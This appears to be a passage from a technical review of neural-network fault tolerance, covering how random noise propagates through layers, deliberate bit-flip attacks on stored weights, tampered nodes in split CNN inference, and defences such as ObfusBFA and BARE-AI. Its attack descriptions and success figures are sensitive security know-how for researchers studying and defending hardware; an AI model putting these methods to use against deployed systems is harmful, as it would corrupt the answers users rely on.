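A follow-up by El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, considers small random crashes instead of the worst case. Its bound applies to networks in which neighbouring neurons in a layer behave similarly, and engineers can use it to compare the fault tolerance of different designs.

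### Why random noise usually shrinks

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, measured how random errors travel through a trained VGG-19 with 92.45% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise 10% as large as the input to one layer's input and compared every later layer with a noise-free run. The error shrank rapidly relative to the correct values as it passed through the later layers. This fits the masking that fault-injection experiments have found.

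The difference from the worst case comes from the direction of the error. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, doubles differences in one direction and shrinks them to a tenth in the other 99. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, because an error could lie entirely in the first direction. A random error of size 1 is spread over all 100 directions, and its typical size after the layer is

√(4/100 + 99 × 0.01/100) ≈ 0.22

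If the useful signal lies in the direction that the layer doubles, the error becomes about nine times smaller relative to the signal. Arora and colleagues found that training produces this alignment. Layers of the trained VGG-19 passed on much more signal relative to noise than layers with random weights, especially from the eighth layer up. An AlexNet trained on correct labels also did better on this measure than one trained on shuffled labels.

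They wanted to estimate how many training examples a network needs. For VGG-19, the best earlier estimate multiplied the norms of the layers and came to about 10¹⁵, orders of magnitude above theirs. Multiplying worst cases gives such a large number because it allows for an error that points in the most damaging direction at every layer.

An attacker can aim an error much closer to that direction than a random error would fall. For a linear classifier with d inputs, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that random noise must be about √d times as large as the best-aimed error to change the answer. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the directions needs an error only about ten times as large as the best-aimed one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that random noise must be at least 15 times as large as aimed noise in an example with 2,500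 inputs. Node 2 of the five-node LeNet-5 chain sends 1,600 values, so if the rest of the network were linear, a tampered node could change the answer with an error about 1/40 the size of the random error needed.

### When random errors do not shrink

Arora and colleagues tested moderate noise spread over a whole layer, but a hardware fault can cause a much larger error. A single flipped high-order bit can produce an error larger in magnitude than the entire feature map. This switches many later ReLUs on or off, so the error no longer propagates as small noise does.

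The other is correlation, because one wrong filter weight causes related errors at many positions. Errors from a reused filter do not behave like independent noise, so Arora and colleagues had to vary the filter's error from position to position in their proof. Their finding is therefore better evidence about a brief fault in an activation than about a corrupted stored weight.

Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*, calculated the effect of correlated noise on a small CNN with one convolutional layer, whose 3,380 activations feed directly into ten outputs. If each activation has independent noise of variance s², an output has a noise variance of s² × Σw². If all the activations shift together, the variance is s² × (Σw)². With 3,380 weights of 0.01, Σw² is 0.338 and (Σw)² is about 1,142. With half of the weights at 0.01 and half at −0.01,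 the shared shift cancels completely. The researchers trained two such networks to almost the same test accuracy, 92.32% and 92.11%, and found that the same amount of shared noise caused output variances that differed by orders of magnitude. Accuracy without faults therefore does not show how well a network handles them.

Random noise can also do more harm the earlier it enters. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, trained small fully connected sigmoid networks on MNIST and added noise to the activations of one hidden layer at a time. Noise in the first hidden layer reduced accuracy more than noise in the last. They attribute this to the later weights. In a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, the weights after the first, second and third hidden layers multiply the noise variance by about 13, 17 and 24. This explanation is incomplete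 because the sigmoid between layers divides the variance by at least 16. The sigmoid also shrinks the differences between the signals for each digit, which may be why early noise still does more harm.

When the layers' constants are large, their worst-case product also allows errors in earlier layers to grow more. *Energy-Efficient Stochastic Computing (SC) Neural Networks for Internet of Things Devices* (2025) calculates this product for a six-layer fully connected network on hardware that rounds its numbers coarsely. An error in the first layer could become hundreds of times larger before the output, while one in the fifth layer could grow only a little. These are worst cases, and in a network like the VGG-19 that Arora and colleagues tested, ordinary noise from an early layer may fade long before the output.

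### Tighter estimates

If faults are random and independent, their errors partly cancel, and it is the squares of the errors that add. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, model a network in which every layer multiplies errors by the same factor λ and adds new errors with an average square of ν. After L layers the average squared error is

ν(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2L−2))

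For the three layers above, with λ = 2 and ν = 0.1² = 0.01, this gives an average squared error of 0.21, or a typical error of 0.46 instead of 0.7. As depth increases, the average squared error levels off if λ is below 1, grows in proportion to depth if λ is 1, and grows exponentially if λ is above 1.

Bacellar and colleagues conclude that shallow networks withstand bit flips better, and their tests on small benchmark networks gave the same result. Li and colleagues found high failure rates in a shallow ConvNet, but the two findings are compatible because the studies used different fault models. Li and colleagues tested one fault per run, while Bacellar and colleagues gave every stored bit the same chance of flipping, so a deeper network receives more faults.

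The worst-case bound can also be tightened. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) calculate an upper bound that holds only for inputs within a chosen distance of a given one. If a ReLU's correct input is −3 and no error in that region can shift it by more than 1, the ReLU always outputs zero and blocks the error, whereas a bound for all inputs has to allow for the error passing through. Their algorithm works through the layers in order, narrowing the possible range of each activation and using it to tighten the next step. Computing time grows in proportion to depth. For very small regions, the bound came close to the exact value at the centre.

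Xu and Sivaranjani's method also works for any run of consecutive layers, so an engineer could calculate how much the nodes after a particular cut can enlarge an error. Their tests used fully connected networks, many of them with random weights and at most 60 neurons per layer, so the computation needed for a large CNN is uncertain. The guarantee also holds only within the chosen region, and a flipped high-order bit can easily push a value outside it.

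Another approach is to measure the growth instead of bounding it. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) adds up the errors that compression causes in each layer of a transformer, a type of network used mainly for text. A computer has checked the proof of its formula for the two-layer case. Because the product of layer factors grows with depth, the paper recommends measuring how much errors shrink per layer on real inputs. This gives smaller numbers but no guarantee for untested inputs.

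### From output error to accuracy

Whether a bounded output error can change the predicted class depends on the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. If the scores as a whole are off by at most E, the gap between any two of them changes by at most √2 × E. In the three-layer example, E is 0.7, so no image with a margin above 0.99 can change class. If 70% of the test images are correctly classified with a margin above 0.99, accuracy stays at 70% or higher under any faults that keep the error within E.

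The true accuracy could be anywhere above that figure. An image with a smaller margin may keep its class, because the error may raise the winning score or barely change the top two scores. With the loose product bound, E is often larger than nearly every margin, which makes the guaranteed accuracy close to zero even for a network that would lose almost no accuracy.

The typical output error does not determine accuracy either, because accuracy also depends on how many images have margins small enough for that error to change their classification, and on how often rare large errors occur. Measured accuracy can also fall abruptly. In the network with one hidden layer that Maksimov and colleagues tested, accuracy hardly changed until the noise on each activation had a standard deviation of about 0.14. At a standard deviation of 1.4, which is more than the sigmoid's whole range, accuracy was 31.6%.

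## Deliberate bit flips in stored weights

Studies of accidental errors measure how often a random fault changes the answer, whereas an attacker wants to know how few stored numbers must change to produce a wrong one. *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) was the first study of this question for neural networks. Li and colleagues published their experiments with random faults the same year.

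The simplest attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) changes a single number, the bias of one output. The last layer adds this bias to the score of one class for every image. If the bias for the digit 3 rises by 20, the network labels an image 3 whenever the original score for 3 was less than 20 below the highest score. With a large enough increase, the network labels every image 3, and its accuracy on ten equally common digits falls to 10%. The paper describes the attack as suitable only when the attacker does not mind being noticed.

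Liu and colleagues' other attack changes weights so that one chosen image gets a wrong label while most other images keep theirs. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack altered roughly 1,000 weights in simulated CNNs for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because a changed weight affects every image, the attack also causes errors on images that the attacker wanted to leave alone. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measured the resulting accuracy loss as 3.86 percentage points on MNIST and 2.35 on CIFAR. The method introduced in that paper reduced the loss to 0.8 and 1.0 points, but it could force wrong labels on only about ten images at a time.

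Both groups changed the numbers in software, but in *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) caused real faults in a microcontroller, a small chip found in household devices. They disturbed the calculation of activation functions, so each fault lasted for one inference and left the stored weights intact. The faults set a ReLU's output to 0, changed a sigmoid's output from y to 1 − y, and reversed the sign of the hyperbolic tangent, which is similar to the sigmoid but ranges from −1 to 1.

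Breier and colleagues then simulated these faults in fully connected MNIST networks with test accuracies between 96.6% and 98.3%. They injected the faults into random neurons in the last hidden layer. To misclassify more than half of the images, they had to corrupt at least half of the layer's neurons when the activation function was sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent, and at least three quarters when it was ReLU. In a layer of 80 neurons, that means 40 or 60 faults during one inference. So many faults are needed because each one causes only a small error. A ReLU stuck at 0 is a crashed neuron in El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's sense, and a sigmoid's output can be wrong by at most 1.

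### One flip in a 32-bit network

A flipped bit in a stored floating-point weight has no such limit. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped single bits in the weights and biases of 19 image classifiers and measured the relative accuracy drop:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The study called a weight or bias vulnerable if flipping a single one of its 32 bits could cause a relative drop in accuracy of more than 0.1. For LeNet-5, this means a fall from 98.81% to below about 89%.

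| Network | Test set | Accuracy before | Weights and biases | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | MNIST | 95.71% | 21,840 | 50.2% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 98.81% | 61,706 | 46.8% |
| AlexNet, reduced version | CIFAR-10 | 83.96% | 2.5 million | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.52% | 61 million | 47.3% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 76.13% | 25.6 million | 47.8% |

*The ImageNet shares are estimates from samples of 20,000 parameters.*

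Each of the 19 networks also had at least one parameter in which flipping a single bit cut accuracy by more than 90% of its original value. For LeNet-5, that would leave accuracy below 10%, no better than guessing.

In the networks where Hong and colleagues compared the two directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did this much harm, and most of the damage came from the top exponent bit (bit 30). Positive weights were more vulnerable than negative ones because a very large negative weight usually produces a negative activation, which ReLU sets to zero. When they replaced ReLU in the small CNN with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. Doubling the layer width did not change the share, and batch normalisation hardly affected it.

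### Thirteen flips in an 8-bit network

Small devices often run quantised networks, which store most of their numbers in fewer bits, typically as 8-bit integers. This limits the error that one flip can cause. Hong and colleagues tested every bit of an 8-bit LeNet-5 that had 99.03% accuracy and found no flip that caused a relative accuracy drop above 0.1.

An attacker who can make several flips can still ruin such a network. Rakin and colleagues showed this in 2019 with their Bit-Flip Attack, which selects a small set of harmful bits in 8-bit weights. They flipped 13 of the 93 million weight bits in ResNet-18, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. When they instead flipped 100 random bits, accuracy fell by less than 1%.

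### Why chosen flips do so much more harm

The results for ResNet-18 and for the larger VGG16, both on ImageNet, show how much the choice of bits matters in each number format.

| Network | Bits flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit | 100 random bits | accuracy drops by less than 1% |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit | 13 chosen bits | accuracy drops from 69.8% to 0.1% |
| VGG16, 32-bit floating point | 1 random bit | about a 1.3% chance of a relative drop above 0.1 |
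| VGG16, 32-bit floating point | bit 30 of a random parameter | 42.1% chance of such a drop |
| VGG16, 32-bit floating point | 1 bit known to be harmful | such a drop is certain |

Harmful bits are rare in quantised networks, so random flips nearly always miss them. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, put the share of bits that attackers need to hit at less than 0.01%. At exactly 0.01%, 100 random flips would hit at least one such bit with a probability of

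1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Chosen errors can also reinforce one another. If 13 errors of equal size push the output in the same direction, their total is 13 times as large as one error, compared with typically only √13, or about 3.6, times as large if their directions are random and independent. Arora and colleagues' noise experiments suggest that later layers also shrink most of each random error.

In 32-bit floating point the gap is smaller, because many parameters have one bit that can do severe damage if flipped. The 1.3% in the table is the share of vulnerable parameters, 42.1%, divided by 32 bits, and Hong and colleagues regard it as a lower bound. They also simulated an attacker who could not control where flips landed in the memory of a program running VGG16, with 25 trials for each of 12 types of memory. On average, 15.6 of the 25 trials caused a relative accuracy drop above 0.1. The most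 fault-prone memory had 24 such trials, and a type with few faults had one. The program crashed in only six of the 300 trials, so a user would usually have seen wrong answers and no error message.

Earlier studies suggested that networks tolerate random errors well. Hong and colleagues cite one in which a CIFAR-10 network lost at most 5% accuracy after random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. Their own CIFAR-10 AlexNet is the same size, but 2,600 random single-bit flips in it would include about 38 harmful ones. The earlier study must therefore have used milder errors or a narrower number format, so its result is weak evidence about the robustness of 32-bit floating-point weights.

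### Attacking a quantised network without knowing its weights

The Bit-Flip Attack requires the exact weights and some test images. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) dropped both requirements in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. They assume an attacker who runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the network and can flip bits in the shared memory. The attacker knows the network's architecture but has no access to its weights, gradients (which show how the network's error changes with each weight) or training data.

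The experiments covered six CNNs and four language models. When flips landed where the attacker intended, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in 81.5–100% of runs, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips. On a real server, median accuracy ended within 0.3 percentage points of guessing for nine of the ten networks. The exception was ResNet50, which fell from 96.1% to 13.4% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 11.2%.

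The attack works because common software keeps a few of a quantised network's numbers, such as the biases, in 32 bits for accuracy. In a ResNet18 with 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one random flip among these 32-bit numbers reduced accuracy by a median of 75 points, while one in the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero. The 8-bit numbers make up as much as 99.8% of a CNN's stored bits, so a random flip almost always hits one of them. Tests with random flips can therefore make a quantised network look much safer than it is. *One Flip Away from Chaos* (Gongye and Fei) also examines single flips outside the weights of quantised networks.

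### Defences and their costs

Capping activations can reduce the damage. Hong and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in the ImageNet AlexNet with ReLU6, which never outputs more than 6. The share of vulnerable parameters fell from 47.3% to 2.8%, but accuracy without any faults also fell, from 56.52% to 39.80%. They then set each layer's cap to the largest activation it had produced on test images, which kept the original accuracy and left 5.3% of the parameters vulnerable. The same method left 12.1% vulnerable in VGG16. Capping did not help against Abumandour and colleagues' attack, because 8-bit arithmetic already clips activations to nearly the same limits.

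Yan and colleagues' defence, ObfusBFA, inserts a random number of dummy operations into the network and its program code. This shifts the critical bits to memory addresses that the attacker cannot predict, so the attacker's chosen flips land at random. The defence therefore depends on random flips being harmless. To check this for program code, the researchers took a mathematics library running ResNet-50 and reversed each of its 154,554 conditional jumps (instructions that choose what the program does next), one at a time. Only 85 reversals reduced accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts.

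The dummy operations do not change the network's accuracy, and Yan and colleagues describe the added time and storage as minimal. They tested ObfusBFA against six attacks and found that it greatly reduced their success rates. The defence is likely to be weaker for networks in 32-bit floating point, where even a random flip has a more than 1% chance of doing serious harm. It may also be weaker against the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, which succeeds with a flip anywhere in a group of numbers and so needs less precise aim. They tested this attack against capped activations and a defence called Aegis.

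*BARE-AI* tries to detect flips after they happen. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, add counters to an accelerator chip that record statistics about each layer's activations, such as the share of zeros and how often extreme values occur. A small classifier on the chip compares these with the patterns of an undamaged network. If it raises an alarm, the system finds the layer whose activations have shifted most and looks for weights far from that layer's usual values. It measures the distance of a weight w as

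z = (w − mean) / standard deviation

and resets outliers towards normal values. Suppose a weight of 0.3 has become 10³⁸ in a layer whose weights average zero. Resetting it to zero leaves an error of 0.3, which the network can probably tolerate.

The system detected up to 98% of attacks on image models and between 74% and 95% on language models, and it restored CNNs to nearly their original accuracy. It increased energy use by less than 3%, chip area by less than 4% and inference time by about 10%, or 6% in a lighter setting. This overhead stays the same however many bits an attacker flips, while error-correcting memory needs additional bits for each flip it must be able to repair. However, the chip must compute with the damaged weights before the counters can register a change, so it may output some wrong answers first. The repair step can also miss an 8-bit weight that a flip has changed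 to another ordinary value.

The defences that Yan and colleagues compare with their own cost more accuracy or time:

| Defence | How it works | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDyve | a second network checks the answers | 9.1% more computation |
| NeuroPots | decoy neurons attract flips, and checksums detect them | 9.7% more time, 1.4% lower accuracy |
| Aegis | the answer comes from a randomly chosen depth in the network | 1.2% lower accuracy |
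| RA-BNN | activations have only two possible values | 2.9% lower accuracy |

Aegis gave ResNet18 little protection against Abumandour and colleagues' attack. It raised the median number of bit flips needed from four to six, and every run still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

### An attacker at one node of a chain

In a chain of devices, an attacker who reaches the memory of one node can flip only the weights stored there. In the LeNet-5 chain, the nodes together hold the same 61,706 weights and biases that Hong and colleagues tested. Node 3 only pools and has no weights. Node 1 holds 156 parameters, and if 46.8% of them are vulnerable, as in the whole network, a single flip in any one of 73 parameters could ruin the chain's accuracy. The true number may be higher, because Hong and colleagues found that in the first layer, negative weights were vulnerable as well as positive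 ones.

The attacker can do this kind of damage without knowing the other nodes' weights. Hong and colleagues kept the first ten layers of VGG16 and ResNet50 unchanged and trained new final layers to recognise traffic signs or flowers. All the vulnerable parameters in the unchanged layers remained vulnerable. A bit flip in an early node's weights can therefore destroy accuracy whatever the later nodes compute.

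Forcing the network to give a particular wrong answer is harder. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the complete network, and Liu and colleagues' single-bias attack on an output requires access to the last node, which Mohammed and colleagues assume is trusted. The 13 flips in the ResNet-18 result were also chosen from the weights of all layers. An attacker limited to one node has fewer bits to choose from and cannot calculate how each flip would affect the final scores, so the same number of flips would probably do less harm in an 8-bit chain.

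All these limits apply to an outsider who can only disturb a node's memory. The owner of a tampered node can set any weight to any value without flipping individual bits. The owner can also turn off *BARE-AI*'s monitoring or read ObfusBFA's random numbers, because both defences run on the node.

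## One tampered node in the chain

The owner of a node can freely change its weights, but in a divided network the node holds only a few layers. Mohammed and colleagues write that people traditionally consider a divided CNN more secure, because earlier attacks on CNN hardware assumed an attacker who knew the architecture, all the weights and the kind of input image, and could see the final answer change. Odetola, Khalid and colleagues (2021), in *FeSHI*, note that some researchers treat dividing a network among several chips as a defence in itself. Asif and colleagues add that dividing the network also helps privacy, because no device sees all the data or the whole model.

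This reasoning confuses secrecy with correctness. Dividing a network can hide the image and most of the weights from any one node, but it does not stop a node from sending wrong numbers. Patel, Hasan and Rahman (2024), in *Detection and Mitigation of Subtle Feature-map Attacks*, still treated it as an open question whether a node with partial information is a serious threat. In a crude test of this four years earlier, Mohammed and colleagues replaced the weights of LeNet's first convolutional layer with a very small number, and accuracy dropped drastically.

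### One layer's weights altered in five ways

For their main experiment, Mohammed and colleagues ran LeNet and AlexNet on Raspberry Pi 3 boards connected by Ethernet. In each test they altered the weights of a single layer on one board. The attacker in their threat model knows only that layer's weights and the feature map that arrives from the previous node. They tried five alterations:

- Scaling multiplies every weight by the same number: 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.4.
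- Random scaling multiplies each weight by its own random number between 0 and 1.
- Swapping exchanges the positions of the largest and the smallest weight.
- Sign reversal turns every positive weight negative and every negative weight positive.
- Replacement overwrites all the weights with random ones that have the same mean and variance.

| Altered layer | Scaled by 0.6 | Scaled by 1.4 | Random scaling | Swapping | Sign reversal | Replacement |
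|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, convolution 1 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 31.3 | 4.6 |
| LeNet, convolution 2 | 99.6 | 100 | 97.3 | 68.6 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| LeNet, convolution 3 | 100 | 100 | 97.3 | 50.3 | 0 | 9.8 |
| LeNet, fully connected 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0 | 2.4 |
| LeNet, fully connected 2 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 0 | 11.6 |
| AlexNet, convolution 1 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 | 36.8 | 12.9 |
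| AlexNet, convolution 2 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 66.4 | 38.5 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| AlexNet, convolution 3 | 98.1 | 99.6 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| AlexNet, convolution 4 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 81.4 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| AlexNet, convolution 5 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 78.8 | 64.4 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| AlexNet, fully connected 1 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 92.9 | 100 | 18.0 | 11.8 |
| AlexNet, fully connected 2 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 93.9 | 100 | 3.3 | 16.0 |
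| AlexNet, fully connected 3 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 92.3 | 99.6 | 0 | 14.0 |

*Reported accuracy in per cent with one layer altered.*

Scaling by up to 40% costs little except in AlexNet's first two layers. Replacement leaves between 2.4% and 16% wherever it happens.

The table includes the first and last layers, although the threat model puts those on trusted nodes. Trusting those nodes does little against a tampered node in the middle of the chain, where sign reversal still leaves 0% in LeNet's third convolution and first fully connected layer and 3.3% in AlexNet's second fully connected layer.

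### Why some changes hurt early layers and others late ones

Mohammed and colleagues explain the pattern by layer type. They say that scaling mostly harms the convolutional layers, which need the most computation, and sign reversal mostly harms the fully connected layers, which need the most memory. LeNet's third convolution does not fit, because sign reversal leaves it at 0%. Its filters cover their whole input, so it works like a fully connected layer. The arithmetic of each alteration explains the pattern better than layer type does.

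Uniform scaling nearly cancels out because ReLU keeps proportions. For any positive number c,

ReLU(c × y) = c × ReLU(y)

If a layer's output becomes 0.6 times as large, the next layer's weighted sums shrink by the same factor, and so on through to the final scores, so the highest score stays the highest. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) uses the same property to build networks with very different weights and identical behaviour, by multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by it.

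Biases break the proportion because they stay the same while the activations shrink. Suppose a unit on the next node computes 2a − 4. With a = 3, it outputs 2. If tampering reduces a to 1.8, the sum is −0.4 and the ReLU outputs 0. Scaling does more harm at an early layer because more biases come after it. In AlexNet, the two layers with the lowest scores after scaling also feed local response normalisation, which does not preserve proportions either.

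Random scaling changes the weights relative to one another, but part of the effect averages out when a sum has many terms. In LeNet, the score is 89.6% for the first convolution, with 25 products per output, and 97.3% for both the second, with 150, and the third, with 400. In AlexNet, the scores rise from 48.3% for the first convolution, with 363 products per output, to 92.9% for the first fully connected layer, with 9,216. The number of products cannot be the only factor, since LeNet's last two layers add up only 120 and 84 products per output, yet their scores are 99.9% and 98.8%. Feature maps that late in the network probably separate the digits so clearly that moderate errors seldom change the answer.

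Reversing the signs of the first layer's weights has almost the same effect as showing the network a photographic negative. Multiplying a pixel x by a reversed weight −w gives the same result as multiplying −x by w. The negative of an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 is 1 − x, so each filter's output differs from the sign-reversed one only by a constant. Experiments with negative images gave scores similar to Mohammed and colleagues' 31.3%. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, found that a LeNet-5 with 99.21% accuracy on normal digits got 34.65% of negative ones right. In *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021), a different small network fell from 99.1% to 29.0%.

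The figure depends on how the network was trained, so it is not a general lower bound for first layers. When Hosseini and colleagues added shifted and mirrored digits to the training data, accuracy on normal digits stayed at about 99%, but accuracy on negative images fell to 12.38%.

Deeper in the network, sign reversal makes the ReLU block positive values and pass negative ones as positive. If a layer computes 5, −3 and 2, the next layer normally receives 5, 0 and 2, but after sign reversal it receives 0, 3 and 0. The active units are now those whose features were not detected, so they tend to support the wrong digits. This would explain scores below the 10% expected from guessing.

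Flipping the signs in the last layer turns scores of 9, 2 and −4 into −9, −2 and 4, so the network picks the class it had ranked lowest, and both networks have 0% accuracy.

Swapping harms convolutional layers much more than fully connected ones because it moves more weights. It exchanges the largest and smallest weights in every channel of a convolution, but only one pair in a fully connected layer, which has a single weight matrix. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, that is two of about 37.7 million weights, and the score stays at 100%. The paper calls the 64.4% for AlexNet's fifth convolution an outlier. The 10.9% for the fourth may be a copying error, because it is identical to the sign-reversal score printed next to it.

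Replacing the weights ruins every layer because what a layer learns in training depends on the position of each weight, which the mean and variance do not capture. The weights (3, −1) and (−1, 3) have the same mean and variance, but for the input (1, 0) the first pair gives 3 and the second gives −1. A check of only these two statistics would therefore miss the change.

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured the effect more carefully. They trained 100 six-layer fully connected networks on MNIST, to an average accuracy of 96.8%, then redrew the weights of one layer at a time from the distribution used to initialize them. Whichever layer they redrew, average accuracy fell to between 9.5% and 10.3%, about what guessing would give. The differences between LeNet's layers, from 2.4% to 12.6%, are therefore probably due to chance. Mohammed and colleagues report only one score per layer, without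 showing how much it varies between random draws.

### What the scores are measured against

Mohammed and colleagues do not report either network's accuracy before tampering. AlexNet's scores near 100% make sense only if they measure agreement with the unaltered network.

The low scores are also odd. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network giving random answers would agree with the original on about 0.1% of images. AlexNet with a replaced layer still scores 9% to 16%, which looks more like chance agreement on a test with about ten classes. The paper does not state how many images or classes the test used.

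LeNet is right on 99% of digits, so its agreement and accuracy are nearly the same. They can differ much more for AlexNet. If the original is right on 56.5% of images and the altered version agrees with it on 84.8%, the altered version's accuracy could be anywhere from 41.3% to 71.7%. Readers can use the table to compare layers and alterations, but not to tell how much accuracy a user would lose.

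### Noise added to one node's output

A tampered node can also keep its weights and change the feature map it sends. *Security Analysis of Capsule Network Inference using Horizontal Collaboration* (Adeyemo, Khalid and colleagues, 2021) tested this mainly on a capsule network. A capsule network replaces single neurons with small groups, called capsules, whose joint output also records a feature's position and orientation. Pooling layers lose much of that information.

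The attacker in this study is an outside company that builds part of the network. It has no access to the training or test data but receives some validation images. The study tests four networks on MNIST: the capsule network, with 8.2 million parameters; an ordinary CNN of the same size, called ConvNet; a LeNet with 1.25 million parameters, about twenty times as many as LeNet-5; and a small version of VGG. Their accuracy without noise was between 98.2% and 99.6%.

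Adeyemo and colleagues added two kinds of noise to the output of one layer at a time. The first was random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, added to 25%, 50% or 75% of the values. An attacker needs to know only the attacked layer to add it. The second was noise from the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each value by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. To calculate that direction, an attacker needs the layers after the attacked one.

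| Network | No noise | Random, first layer | Random, last layer | Aimed, first layer | Aimed, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 99.6 | 98.8 | 4 | about 9 | 18.9 |
| LeNet | 99.1 | 99 | 5.5 | 89.1 | 75.4 |
| Mini-VGG | 99.1 | 98.5 | 20 | 73.8 | 86 |
| ConvNet | 98.2 | 97 | 7.4 | 82 | 1 |

*Accuracy in per cent. The random noise affects half of the layer's output values.*

Random noise in the first layer lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in all four networks, which agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding that later layers shrink random errors. Noise in layers closer to the output did more damage. With noise in LeNet's second pooling layer, accuracy fell from 99% to 75% and then 50% as the share of noisy values rose. Noise on half of the values in ConvNet's last convolution reduced accuracy to 42%.

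The results for the last layer are harder to explain. Several accuracies are below 10%, which is worse than guessing, and it made almost no difference whether the noise affected a quarter of the values or three quarters. Noise that merely hid the right answer would gradually push accuracy towards 10%. The paper does not explain these results, and they are weak evidence of what random noise does in general.

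Aimed noise did far more harm than random noise in the capsule network's first layer, leaving about 9% accuracy instead of 98.8%. In LeNet's last layer, random noise did more harm, leaving 5.5% accuracy compared with 75.4% after aimed noise, probably because the two kinds of noise differed in strength. The paper describes the aimed changes as small but doesn't give their size, so its two sets of results do not show how much an attacker gains from knowing the later layers.

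A larger network also withstood random noise in the middle. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* reports a test of VGG19, split after layer 20, on the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images (small photographs in 100 classes). "Severe" noise reduced accuracy by 0.57 percentage points and "extreme" noise by 8.29. The extreme setting added noise to only half of the samples, so accuracy on those samples fell by roughly 17 points.

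### Values set to zero in hardware

Odetola and colleagues studied tampering with the circuit itself. A company that wants to run a CNN on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, may pay outside designers to build some of the layers. In the *FeSHI* threat model, the company builds the first and last layers itself, and any of the outside designers may be malicious. Each outside designer receives sample inputs and correct outputs for its own layers so that it can check that the circuit works. It does not learn what the images show or how the network classifies them.

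When the hidden circuit becomes active, it sets some of the layer's output values to zero. The group measured how many zeros LeNet tolerates on MNIST:

| Attacked layer | Output values | Zeros for a 10% loss of accuracy | For a 50% loss | For a 90% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3,456 | 1,008 (29%) | 2,304 (67%) | 3,168 (92%) |
| Second convolution | 1,024 | 384 (38%) | 640 (63%) | 896 (88%) |

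The network tolerates many of these crashed neurons because losing a value introduces an error no larger than the value itself. Accuracy falls by 10% only after more than a quarter of the first layer's output is lost.

The hidden circuit affects only some images. In one version of the attack on the first convolution, it activated for 10 to 20 images in each batch of 200. Even if accuracy on those images fell by 90 points, overall accuracy would fall by only about 5 to 9 points. Such a chip could pass an ordinary accuracy test, particularly if the tester does not know exactly how accurate the network should be.

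The abstract describes the additional hardware as negligible, with up to 2% more logic and less than 1% more resources overall. The detailed measurements show larger differences, with the altered design needing up to 6.83% more logic and up to 7.15% more time on LeNet. An inspector who could compare it with an untampered version would have a reasonable chance of noticing the tampering.

The paper reports accuracy results only for LeNet's first two convolutions, and the threat model places the first of these on a trusted node. For the CIFAR-10 network, it reports hardware overhead and how often the circuit became active, but not accuracy. All the tests used a single FPGA board, although the attack is meant for networks split across several.

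### A 62% average drop and a filter

In 2023, Adeyemo and other members of the group published *StAIn*, which combines stronger attacks with a defence. The attacker uses the feature maps on its own node and knows very little about the rest of the network. The tests covered LeNet, a capsule network, Mini-VGG and the much larger VGG16. On average, the attacks reduced accuracy by 62%. A small CNN that filters the feature map after the attack brought average accuracy back to 75.1%.

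Later work by Asif and colleagues credits the 62% average to the earlier attack on capsule networks by Adeyemo and colleagues (2021), but that study does not contain that figure.

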